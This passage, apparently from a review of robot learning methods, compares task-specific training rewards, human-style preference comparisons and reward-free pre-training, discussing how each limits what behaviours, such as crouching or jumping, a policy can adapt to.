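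This approach is less convincing for tasks that the training rewards don't cover. Whoever writes those rewards also decides what later users can ask for with a few answers. Grigsby and colleagues point out that new simulated environments are becoming easier to generate, but anticipating every objective remains hard. Their walker trained on 10,000 bodies, but it could not learn to crouch without the reward-free part of the method. Behaviors favored by the training rewards can also carry over to new tasks, as the preference for grasping the door handle did.

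Dong and colleagues replace the training rewards with comparisons. They argue that rewards for many tasks would need a consistent meaning across environments, whereas a comparison doesn't depend on the scale of any reward. In their experiments the labels still come from hidden reward functions, but people could in principle provide them, which would remove the need to write reward formulas. Somebody must still choose which tasks to label, and Dong and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If nobody labels jumping or anything like it, there is no more reason to expect the transformer to recognise it than to expect ANOLE to.

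Pre-training without rewards needs no list of tasks, so the range of recorded behaviour limits what the policy can adapt to instead. If the robot never left the ground in the data, a frozen model probably can't produce a jump for people to choose in the comparisons.
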